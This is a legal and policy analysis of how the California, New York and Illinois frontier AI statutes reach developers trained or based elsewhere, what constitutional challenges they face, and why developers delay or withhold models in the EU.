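New York's legislature first passed a rather different law in June 2025. Its coverage depended mainly on how much a developer spent on training, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Governor Hochul signed it with agreed amendments on 19 December 2025, and the bill making those amendments became Chapter 96 on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

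| | June 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developer with the heaviest duties | Has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models | Had revenues above $500 million, with affiliates |
| Duties for other frontier developers | None | Transparency reports, incident reports, no misleading statements |
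| Does the developer's own use count as deployment? | Yes, with exceptions such as development and testing | No |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous deployment | Yes | No |
| Territorial link | Developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same |

The revenue test removes some companies from the class of large developers and adds others. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the test as narrowing the class, which is true for start-ups. A company that had spent $300 million of investors' money on training but earned only $20 million would have had every duty under the June text, and now has only the basic ones. But a phone manufacturer with $50 billion in revenue that trained its first frontier model for $60 million is now a large frontier developer, and the June text wouldn't have covered it at all.

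The June text measured cost at average published US cloud prices on the day training started. At the speed in the running example, 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours, so the run would cost more than $100 million only if a chip rented for more than about $1.78 an hour. As chips got cheaper, models of the same size would gradually have fallen outside the law. Under the amended test, cheaper compute instead brings more developers under the law, because more of them can afford to use more than 10^26 operations.

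*Distillation* means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs to give it similar abilities with much less compute. The June text counted such a model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million to train. Removing this rule changed little for firms that copy American models cheaply, because they mostly had no duties under it anyway. The duties applied only to "large developers", those that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models, and a firm that had spent $6 million on one distilled model was far below that threshold. The rule mainly affected the small, cheap versions that leading laboratories make of their own largest models. Those versions are now outside the Act unless their own training takes more than 10^26 operations, since neither state's definition expressly counts the compute used to train the larger model.

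The amendment also removed the provision that came closest to controlling releases. The June text forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Since deployment included the developer's own use, the ban could have applied to a model used only inside the company. The June text also treated the escape of a model's weights as a reportable incident if it gave evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was hurt.

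Summaries written that winter may give the wrong test for New York. The comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still uses the $100 million test, while Gluck's chart, published a month later, uses the $500 million revenue test that became law.

### The Singapore company before and after reinforcement learning

The Singapore company's model, at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, is not a frontier model under either state's law. Having customers in New York doesn't change this, because section 1425 only narrows the class of frontier models. So the company has all the EU duties for a model with systemic risk, but no duties under either state law.

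This assumes that the company planned to stop there. If, when it started pre-training on 1 April 2027, it already planned to add enough reinforcement learning to pass 10^26, it was a frontier developer under SB 53's definition from that day. California would find that plan hard to prove, because the best evidence would be budgets and chip reservations, which the company holds.

Now suppose that the company finishes pre-training, finds the model weak at writing code and decides in July to spend another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^26. If the extra training runs at the same pace as pre-training, the model will pass the threshold on the fourth day. But the company becomes a frontier developer as soon as the extra training starts, because it already intends to pass the threshold.

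As SB 53 is worded, the company then has duties in California even if it has no customers there. New York's law applies once the company offers the improved model to its New York customers, and the company must publish a transparency report by that day. Whether it also needs a framework depends on revenues in 2026. It would need one if it had revenues of $300 million and another company with the same parent had revenues of $400 million.

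The June version is still below the threshold, so if some customers keep using it, the company doesn't have to report incidents that involve only that version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the two versions are one model, and the same duties apply throughout.

It also matters who does the extra training. Suppose the Singapore company licenses its weights to the Munich firm, which runs the same 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning itself. The resulting model could be identical. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Munich firm used a tenth of that, and the Singapore company stopped at 9.6 × 10^25. On this reading, neither is a frontier developer, and no one has to publish anything. California could try to attribute the whole total to the Munich firm, since the definition of a frontier model includes the original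 training run. That might make the model a frontier model, but the firm still wouldn't have "used" another company's compute.

### A Chinese open-weight developer

Suppose a company in Hangzhou with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in China and publishes the weights for anyone to download. It has no office or paying customers in the United States.

The company is a frontier developer in both states. The wording of California's law requires nothing more for the company to be covered. In New York, offering the weights worldwide arguably counts as deploying the model in the state, and the model operates there once someone in the state runs it. The company must publish a transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework or have to send summaries of internal use. The civil penalties for breaking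 the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers, so this company would face little consequence for breaking them.

Whether a developer counts as a large frontier developer depends partly on who controls it. If a conglomerate with $2 billion in revenue controls the developer, the developer is a large frontier developer and needs a framework. If the conglomerate holds a minority stake without control, the conglomerate's revenue doesn't count.

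A model with many parameters may also fall below the states' compute threshold. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, only some of the parameters process each token, and only those count toward the compute estimate. Training a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion per token on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Its developer would then have no duties under either law, however capable the model was.

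Incident reporting works poorly for open-weight models because the developer can't see what people do with their copies, and both laws require it to report only incidents it discovers or has reason to believe occurred. If someone removes a model's safeguards and the altered copy causes a death, the developer may learn of it from the news. Neither statute specifies whether the altered copy is still one of "its frontier models". The developer could argue that it never trained that version, and the state could answer that a small change doesn't make the model someone else's.

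### A San Francisco developer that trains in Texas

A San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in a Texas data centre is a large frontier developer under SB 53. The law's definitions don't depend on where the chips or the head office are, but a head office in San Francisco gives California an obvious connection to the company if anyone challenges the law's reach. If the company moved its head office to Austin, that connection would be weaker, but the company would still meet the definitions.

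New York's Act applies only if a company develops, deploys or operates the model in New York. Suppose that for three months after training, only the company's staff in San Francisco use the model. California's rules on internal use apply during those months, but New York's Act doesn't, because nobody has developed, deployed or operated the model there. If a team in the company's Manhattan office helped to train it, the Act applies before any release, because the model was developed partly in New York. Otherwise, the Act applies when the first New York customer gets access. A company can therefore keep an internal model outside New York's law by developing and using it elsewhere, but it has no comparable way to avoid California's.

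### Illinois and possible changes in California

Illinois has since passed a similar law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive law of this kind and gives the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

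The main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied, and must publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028, but the Act's employee protections and ownership filings start on 1 January 2027.

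Illinois combines California's and New York's approaches to territory. As in California's law, the definitions and main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that preceded the final bill, require no link to the state. The ownership filing in the final bill, *SB0315*, is like New York's section 1428 and applies only to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. The final bill appears to have no general limit like section 1425, so the Korean company that sells only to Korean banks could make the same argument in Illinois as in California.

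Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will supply their models in these states as well as in the rest of the country. Because the laws share the same thresholds, a company can easily work out whether all three cover it, but a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations falls outside all three.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. Under the current compute test, companies can predict this fairly well because they plan their training runs, but outsiders struggle to check because many developers keep their training compute secret. The Department can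 only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold stays until the legislature amends it.

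## May a US state regulate a model trained in another state or country?

As worded, California's SB 53 covers a company in Seoul that trains a frontier model in Korea and sells it only to Korean banks. US constitutional law determines whether California may apply the law to such a company. A developer sued by California or New York could make three arguments, all of which the state would have to defeat: that the court has no power over the developer, that the statute extends too far beyond the state's borders, and that federal law has displaced the statute.

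### Can a court in the state hear the case?

*Personal jurisdiction* is a court's power over a particular defendant, and the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits it. A state's courts can hear any claim against a company that is "at home" there, which normally means that it is incorporated in the state or has its head office there. The San Francisco developer that trains in Texas therefore can't contest a California court's personal jurisdiction. Courts can hear a claim against an out-of-state company only if the company deliberately did business in the state and the claim arises from or relates to that business.

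Under *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), a state's courts can hear a claim against an out-of-state company even if the company's business in that state did not cause the injury. A woman died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and sold it in Washington State, and argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the crash. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in Montana because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model there.

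Suppose the Singapore company adds enough reinforcement learning to take its model past 10^26 operations, and New York sues because the company published no transparency report. After *Ford*, having trained the model in the Emirates would hardly help the company if it was selling the model to New Yorkers. California would have a harder time suing over an unreleased model that the company uses only in Singapore, because the company's customers in California have never used it.

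Online services raise a further difficulty because a website looks the same everywhere. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian who had bought sportswear online with his phone sued Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment. He alleged that Shopify had put tracking software on the phone and used his data to build a profile of him. Shopify argued that it treated California like everywhere else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company needn't single out a state to be sued there. Shopify could be sued in California because it allegedly knew the phone was there and deliberately took data from it.

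A developer that sells access through a programming interface usually knows more than that about its customers, since it bills them and processes what they type. The Singapore company would struggle to keep a case about its Californian customers out of a federal court in California. But *Briskin* doesn't bind California's state courts or any court in New York. New York's statute on jurisdiction over out-of-state defendants is also narrower, but it covers a company that contracts to supply services in the state, if the claim arises from those contracts.

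Downloadable weights give a state a weaker basis for jurisdiction. The Hangzhou company that publishes its weights has no paying customers in the United States and may not know where its downloads go. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English manufacturer sold its machines to Americans through an independent distributor, and one of the machines injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear his claim, although the justices in the majority disagreed about why. A worldwide upload looks similar and doesn't even involve a sale. A court would be more likely to hear the case if the developer sold technical support to Californian firms or licensed the model to cloud companies there.

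The RAISE Act may therefore cover developers over whom New York's courts lack personal jurisdiction. The Act could cover the Hangzhou company because a student in Rochester runs its weights, but the company could still have a good objection to being sued in New York.

### Beer, cantaloupes and pork

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer that states may not interfere too much with such commerce, even when Congress has done nothing, a limit called the *dormant Commerce Clause*. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina divides the doctrine into a ban on discriminating against other states, a limit on regulating conduct outside the state, and a test that weighs a law's burdens against its benefits.

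The ban on discrimination is the part that practically all the justices accept. Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University told Axios for *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that the core of the argument against state AI laws depends on the law favouring local companies. SB 53 doesn't favour them, since it treats a training run in Sacramento the same as one in Seoul. The RAISE Act's one awkward provision is its exemption for academic research, which covers only universities in New York, so a Californian university could call it discriminatory. But few universities could afford to train a frontier model, and a court could probably fix the exemption without changing the rest of the Act.

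The leading case on regulating conduct outside the state is *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required beer suppliers to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighbouring states, which limited their freedom to cut prices in Massachusetts. The Supreme Court struck down the law, writing that a state may not directly control commerce wholly outside its borders and that courts should look at a law's practical effect.

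The balancing test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which held that a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, although the company had a packing plant just across the border in California. The state's only aim was to improve the reputation of its growers. The Court pointed out that it wasn't dealing with a safety law (Bullock 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*).

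Pork producers relied on both cases in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the pork sold in the United States but produce hardly any, so most of the cost fell on farms in other states. All nine justices refused to read *Healy* as forbidding every law with large effects elsewhere.

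The producers also lost on the *Pike* balancing test, but only by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed about the reason. Three justices thought that judges can't weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. Four thought that the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden, partly because they could change their methods or stop selling in California. Five justices rejected this second view, but Mezzina explains that lower courts may still have to treat it as controlling. Six justices would keep some form of the balancing test, so AI developers can still invoke it.

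### How far does the pork analogy go?

California's pork law applied to pork sold in California, so a farmer in Iowa could keep sows in small pens without breaking it if the pork was sold elsewhere. SB 53's coverage depends on training, not on a sale in California.

Mezzina imagines a different pork law that makes it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely if their meat later reaches California. He thinks this would raise serious constitutional questions even after *Ross*, because the state would be regulating the farm rather than the sale. SB 53 goes further, since it applies even if the model never reaches California. A comparable pork law would require every farmer anywhere with more than a million pigs to publish a welfare plan.

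*Ross* suggests that such a law would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law on company takeovers, and the *Ross* majority explained that case as one about a state directly regulating transactions by people with no connection to it. California would be doing much the same to the Seoul company. William Jay, another lawyer on the panel, adds that the Due Process Clause stops a state from punishing people for conduct with which it has no valid connection. The company could rely on that even if the Court abandoned the dormant Commerce Clause.

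At least part of SB 53 could survive such a challenge. Allon Kedem, the panel's third lawyer, points out that state courts often read a broadly worded law as applying only inside the state, to avoid a constitutional problem. California's courts already presume that the legislature didn't mean its statutes to apply outside the state. On that reading, the Seoul company would win its case, but the law would still apply to developers that serve Californians.

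California's power is less clear if a developer's only link to the state is its head office. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required sellers living in the state to pay artists 5% of the price when their works were resold, even if the sale took place in New York. The court struck down the law for sales outside the state, holding that the seller's residence wasn't enough to let California regulate them. The San Francisco developer could cite this decision if it trained a model in Texas and released it only there. But the decision relied on a broad reading of *Healy* that *Ross* has since narrowed, and California could answer that a San Francisco company can write and publish its safety documents in San Francisco.

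Models are also harder than pork to tailor to each state. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest more cheaply, but a developer can't afford to pre-train a separate model for each state. Kedem asks whether AI companies can divide their markets at all. Some can block users by location, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control where people run it. This difficulty would be a strong objection to a law that required changes to the model itself, but it is a weaker objection to SB 53, because a developer can train one model, publish one report about it, and sell the same model everywhere.

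Jay argues that if a developer has to make disclosures before it may release a model anywhere, it needs one state's permission to do business in the others. SB 53 does require a transparency report by the day of release, and as worded this applies to a release in Texas. "Permission" is too strong, though, because no California official has to approve the report.

### Does New York's territorial limit make its law safer?

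New York's law is safer from legal challenge than California's because its territorial limit excludes the Seoul company, so a court doesn't have to read the Act narrowly to uphold it.

Of the limit's three verbs, "developed", "deployed" and "operating", the last is the most open to legal challenge. New York can regulate a company that develops a model in Buffalo because the work happens on the state's territory. If a company deploys a model to customers in Manhattan, the case resembles *Ross*. For "operating", Mezzina expects courts to ask whether a developer can break New York's law without having directed any conduct towards New York. A developer may have done so if a student downloads its weights in Rochester. A court could protect this developer and still apply the Act to companies with New York customers.

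The limit also restricts only which models the Act covers, not where reportable incidents happen. Once the Singapore company offers its enlarged model in New York, it must report critical safety incidents involving that model anywhere, including in Jakarta. New York can defend this by arguing that a model that escapes its developer's control in Jakarta may be just as dangerous to New Yorkers who use the same model. That defence is weaker if New Yorkers can't use the model and its only link to the state is a few engineers in Manhattan who helped develop it.

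### Do these laws regulate training nationwide?

Opponents also have a broader objection that applies beyond unusual cases such as the Seoul company. Perault and Ramaswamy, who both work for Andreessen Horowitz, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. The firm argues in *Who Regulates AI* that a state that sets rules for how companies build models in effect sets them for the whole industry. A developer trains one model for the entire country, so if California made it change the training run, customers in Texas would get the changed model too.

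The usual reply is that the laws require developers to disclose information but let them decide how to train their models. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's similar statute to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and lets investors judge those risks. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, calls SB 53 a light transparency law and thinks the state frontier laws would probably survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. A state can also argue that many of the companies have local ties. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their head offices in California.

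A large developer must do slightly more than disclose, because it must also follow the framework it publishes. If a company promises in its framework to protect unreleased weights in certain ways, California can enforce that promise at a data centre in Texas. But the company largely chooses what to promise. The objection was stronger against New York's June 2025 text, which banned unreasonably dangerous deployments. Andreessen Horowitz and Bullock both wrote before New York removed that ban.

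Under current law, after *Ross*, the reply is the better argument. Practical effects in other states aren't enough to invalidate a statute, and under *Pike* the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argues that judges almost never have good data on the costs and benefits of state AI laws. If so, that mostly helps the states, because a challenger without data can't easily prove an excessive burden. The burden of complying with different state laws has also shrunk. New York's 2026 amendment brought its law into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

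Bullock's analysis has a gap too, because it concentrates on discrimination and excessive burdens, while SB 53's weak point is that its text requires no link to California. He also takes *Ross* to mean that nondiscriminatory laws are generally safe, although six justices kept the balancing test.

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor to the RAISE Act that would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use. If New York capped the computing power for a training run in Texas, it could no longer argue that it was asking only for information.

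The people making these arguments have interests in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies and says it speaks for start-ups, or "Little Tech". The lawyers on its panel come from Arnold & Porter, King & Spalding and Goodwin, according to a16z's *Preemption, Explained*. Arnold & Porter also wrote *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups. Yet a start-up below the compute threshold has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and one below the revenue threshold is exempt from the heavier duties. On the other side, Bullock's institute works on legal responses to the risks of AI, and state attorneys general are defending their own powers. The panel's lawyers are more cautious than a16z. Mezzina, for example, accepts that practical effects in other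 states no longer decide the matter.

### Foreign affairs

A foreign developer can also argue that the Constitution leaves dealings with other countries to the federal government. The closest precedent, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), also concerned a California disclosure law. The state required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could claim on them. The president had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France to settle such claims by other means. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law was invalid because it interfered with the president's foreign policy.

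The Singapore company could point out that SB 53, like the law in *Garamendi*, uses a company's business in California as grounds to demand information about conduct abroad. But California lost *Garamendi* because of the president's agreements with other governments, and there appears to be no comparable agreement about AI developers' safety reports. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court said its decisions on such agreements were limited to a narrow set of circumstances. The company's argument could become much stronger if the United States agreed with other governments on a single system for reporting AI incidents and a state demanded something incompatible.

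### The executive order and the litigation task force

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes how the order presents state regulation as a threat to national security and American leadership in AI. That language doesn't override any state law. Congress can override state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president can't do so just by announcing a policy, and Bullock notes that Trump doesn't claim to in the order.

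The order instead told federal officials to find other ways to weaken these laws:

- *Lawsuits.* The attorney general launched an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Its job is to challenge state AI laws as undue interference with interstate commerce, as conflicting with federal law, or on any other ground.
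- *A list of onerous laws.* The Commerce Department had to publish one by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reported that spring that it hadn't yet done so.
- *Money.* States with laws on the list could lose federal broadband grants that they had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Bullock puts the total for all states at more than $21 billion, but cites the view that California and New York can afford to go without.
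- *Federal agencies.* The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a transparency standard that would override state ones, which comes closest to threatening SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws.

A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name, but the signed version mentioned only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Bullock still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A year later, no reported lawsuit by the task force or a company appears to have challenged either statute.

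xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block Colorado's law, and in April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes. That argument would be hard to use against SB 53, which regulates catastrophic risk and doesn't mention such differences. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled, so the case set no precedent on how far a state may regulate developers elsewhere.

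A second xAI lawsuit, filed in December 2025, is more relevant to SB 53. It challenged a different California law, which requires generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's claim that the law destroys trade secrets by forcing disclosure. A broad ruling for xAI could encourage a similar challenge to SB 53, although SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

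On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deception, which rest on general state law. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits. OpenAI answers that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, the case won't test how far California can go against companies based elsewhere, but it shows that a state can challenge how a company develops its models without using a frontier AI statute.

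As of 6 December 2026, Congress hasn't overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though bills now before it could change that. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the past year as the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. New York is preparing to enforce its law and, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), has already opened registration for large frontier developers.

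## What happens when a developer keeps its model out of a market?

A developer can avoid the EU's rules for general-purpose models by not supplying the Union, whereas refusing Californian customers doesn't clearly take it outside SB 53. The Singapore company has three choices:

- *Comply everywhere.* It trains and sells one model that meets the EU's rules, so customers in Jakarta get the same model as customers in Germany.
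- *Make a separate version or release.* It gives Germans a different model, fewer features, extra filters or a later launch date.
- *Stay out.* It refuses European customers and forbids others to bring the model into the Union.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the first outcome, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide although no other government requires it. She gives five conditions for it:

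- The regulated market is large.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to make its rules stick.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. German customers stay in Germany, whereas a training run can move to the Emirates.
- Companies can't cheaply make one product for the regulated market and another for everyone else.

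The first four conditions mostly explain why a company complies inside the EU. The fifth determines whether it also complies outside.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the Commission's draft of the AI Act. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to spread, especially the rules for "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. This was mainly because some rules would force "early forking", where a developer changes something fundamental near the start of development and then maintains two products in parallel. They expected less spread for credit scoring, where products already differ by region. They also warned that if compliance made products much more expensive or worse, customers might stop buying them and companies might leave the EU.

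Later events haven't really tested this forecast. The amendments of July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules. The draft contained no special duties for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that lawmakers might add some, and that even if they didn't, developers might build these models to meet EU requirements to help the firms that use them.

They also considered a second kind of Brussels effect, in which other governments copy EU law, and thought the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter rules than the EU's. That has been true of federal law. But SB 53 expressly covers models that a developer uses only internally, while the AI Act does not expressly cover them.

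### When is the European market worth entering?

Suppose the Singapore company expects a margin of $500 million a year in the EU, after the cost of serving its customers there. Complying with the AI Act costs $50 million and delays the European launch by six weeks, which loses the company about $58 million in margin. A second developer has the same compliance cost and delay, but expects a margin of only $40 million a year.

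| First year, in $ million | Large European business | Small European business |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without the rules | 500 | 40 |
| Lost through a six-week delay | −58 | −5 |
| Compliance | −50 | −50 |
| Gain or loss from entering | +392 | −15 |

The first company enters and the second stays out. With these costs, a developer breaks even at a margin of about $56.5 million. The EU is the same size for both companies, so whether Bradford's condition about market size holds depends on how much of the market each developer expects to win.

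The result for the small business depends on the assumptions. If the $50 million is a one-off cost and the model sells for a second year, the loss of $15 million becomes a gain of $25 million. A developer that already writes risk assessments for California can reuse some of them, which lowers the cost of entering the EU.

The risk of a fine, by contrast, gives a company with large sales elsewhere and a small European business an extra reason to stay out. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land, a trade news site, reports. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, a 5% chance of the maximum fine is an expected cost of $30 million, however little the company sells in Europe.

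### Why rules about training are hard to confine to one market

Once a developer decides to enter a market, it has to choose between selling the same model everywhere and training a separate version for that market. Pre-training the Singapore company's model takes about 54 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a second run just for Europe would cost about $108 million, excluding engineers' pay.

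Suppose that leaving out websites that have opted out of data mining makes the model slightly worse and costs the company $30 million in sales outside the EU. Accepting that loss is cheaper than training a second model, so the company sells everyone the model that respects European opt-outs. Now suppose the EU required a filter on certain answers, which would also cost $30 million in sales if the company applied it worldwide. Running the filter only for European accounts might cost $2 million, so the company would do that, and the rule would have no effect elsewhere.

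The cost of a second training run can also keep a model out of Europe if the developer considers European rules only after training. A developer with a European margin of $40 million won't spend $108 million to retrain. A rule about training therefore tends either to spread worldwide or to keep the model out of the market, while developers can comply with rules about filters, features and release dates in one market alone.

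### Meta's multimodal Llama models

The best-documented case of a developer keeping its models out of a market is a partial one. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold its next *multimodal* Llama models from customers in the EU. Multimodal models can process images, audio or video as well as text, and Llama is the family of models whose weights Meta publishes. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes the company's reason as "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

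According to Axios, Meta's problem was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act, which was still being finalised. Meta wanted to train on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes the events in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meta presented its plan in March 2024, the regulator raised concerns, and in June Meta said it would pause the training. The European data protection authorities issued a joint opinion in December. Meta then revised its plan and was due to start training on 27 May 2025.

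The dispute over training on European posts doesn't fully explain the withdrawal. It didn't prevent Meta from selling Europeans a model trained without those posts, and Meta kept offering its text-only models in the EU. Meta also planned to launch the multimodal model in the United Kingdom because it saw less uncertainty there, though the UK's data protection law was nearly identical. Meta said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. All three companies faced the same law, so part of the explanation must be Meta's own judgment of the risk, or its wish to pressure regulators.

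### Licences that exclude Europeans

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there receive no rights to the multimodal models. Meta's licences have contained this exclusion since Llama 3.2.

The clause excludes European developers, but it doesn't keep the model out of the European market. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based elsewhere may build a product on these models and sell it in the EU, and even have its EU-based staff do the work. A company in Austin can sell a Llama 4 tool in Munich, while a Munich company can't build the same tool, even for customers in Brazil. On the Commission's reading of who counts as a provider, a clause this narrow probably doesn't exempt Meta from the AI Act.

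Meta's FAQ gives no reason for the clause, but the GDPR dispute fits better than the AI Act as an explanation. Llama 4 appeared seven weeks before Meta was due to start training on European posts. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the Act's transparency rules motivated the clause. However, Meta was using the same wording in 2024, well before the Act's duties for models applied, and a model on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. Those duties also cover text-only models, which Meta didn't withhold.

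The Chinese company Tencent goes further. The licence for its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0, which Tencent (2025) released on 28 September 2025, covers the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users may not run the model, distribute it or display its output in those places. Tencent gives no reason. The AI Act can't explain the British exclusion, because the United Kingdom has no equivalent law. Tencent used the same three exclusions for a video model in December 2024. Data protection law may be a common factor, but that is a guess.

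### Late launches

A company may enter the market late, with a reduced version. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in 2023 and began offering it in 41 European countries in March 2025. Meta blamed a "complex regulatory system" for the delay in *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes it to privacy concerns raised by the Irish regulator. It adds that Europeans couldn't create images or ask questions about them, because the assistant lacked the multimodal model. Meta made the European version by leaving features out, without a second training run.

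Apple's delays have a different legal cause, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that can require the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. Apple cited the DMA when it held back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU in 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), which asks whether companies might have more strategic reasons for such delays. In June 2026, Apple said it couldn't yet launch Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple had proposed an EU-only version and complained that the Commission had accepted none of its suggestions.

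The DMA applies to Apple because Apple controls the phone, so a developer that only sells a model doesn't face the same obligations. Competition law can also bring more models into a market. Bloomberg's *Meta Hit by EU Warning to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in February the Commission threatened to act against Meta for keeping other companies' assistants off WhatsApp.

### How common are delays?

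The broadest evidence so far comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, which examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta's rate was the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the United Kingdom.

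The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases, evidently combining the EU and British cases. They tentatively attribute 56 mainly to regulation, most often data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They find no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. The British delays are consistent with this, because Britain has no AI Act.

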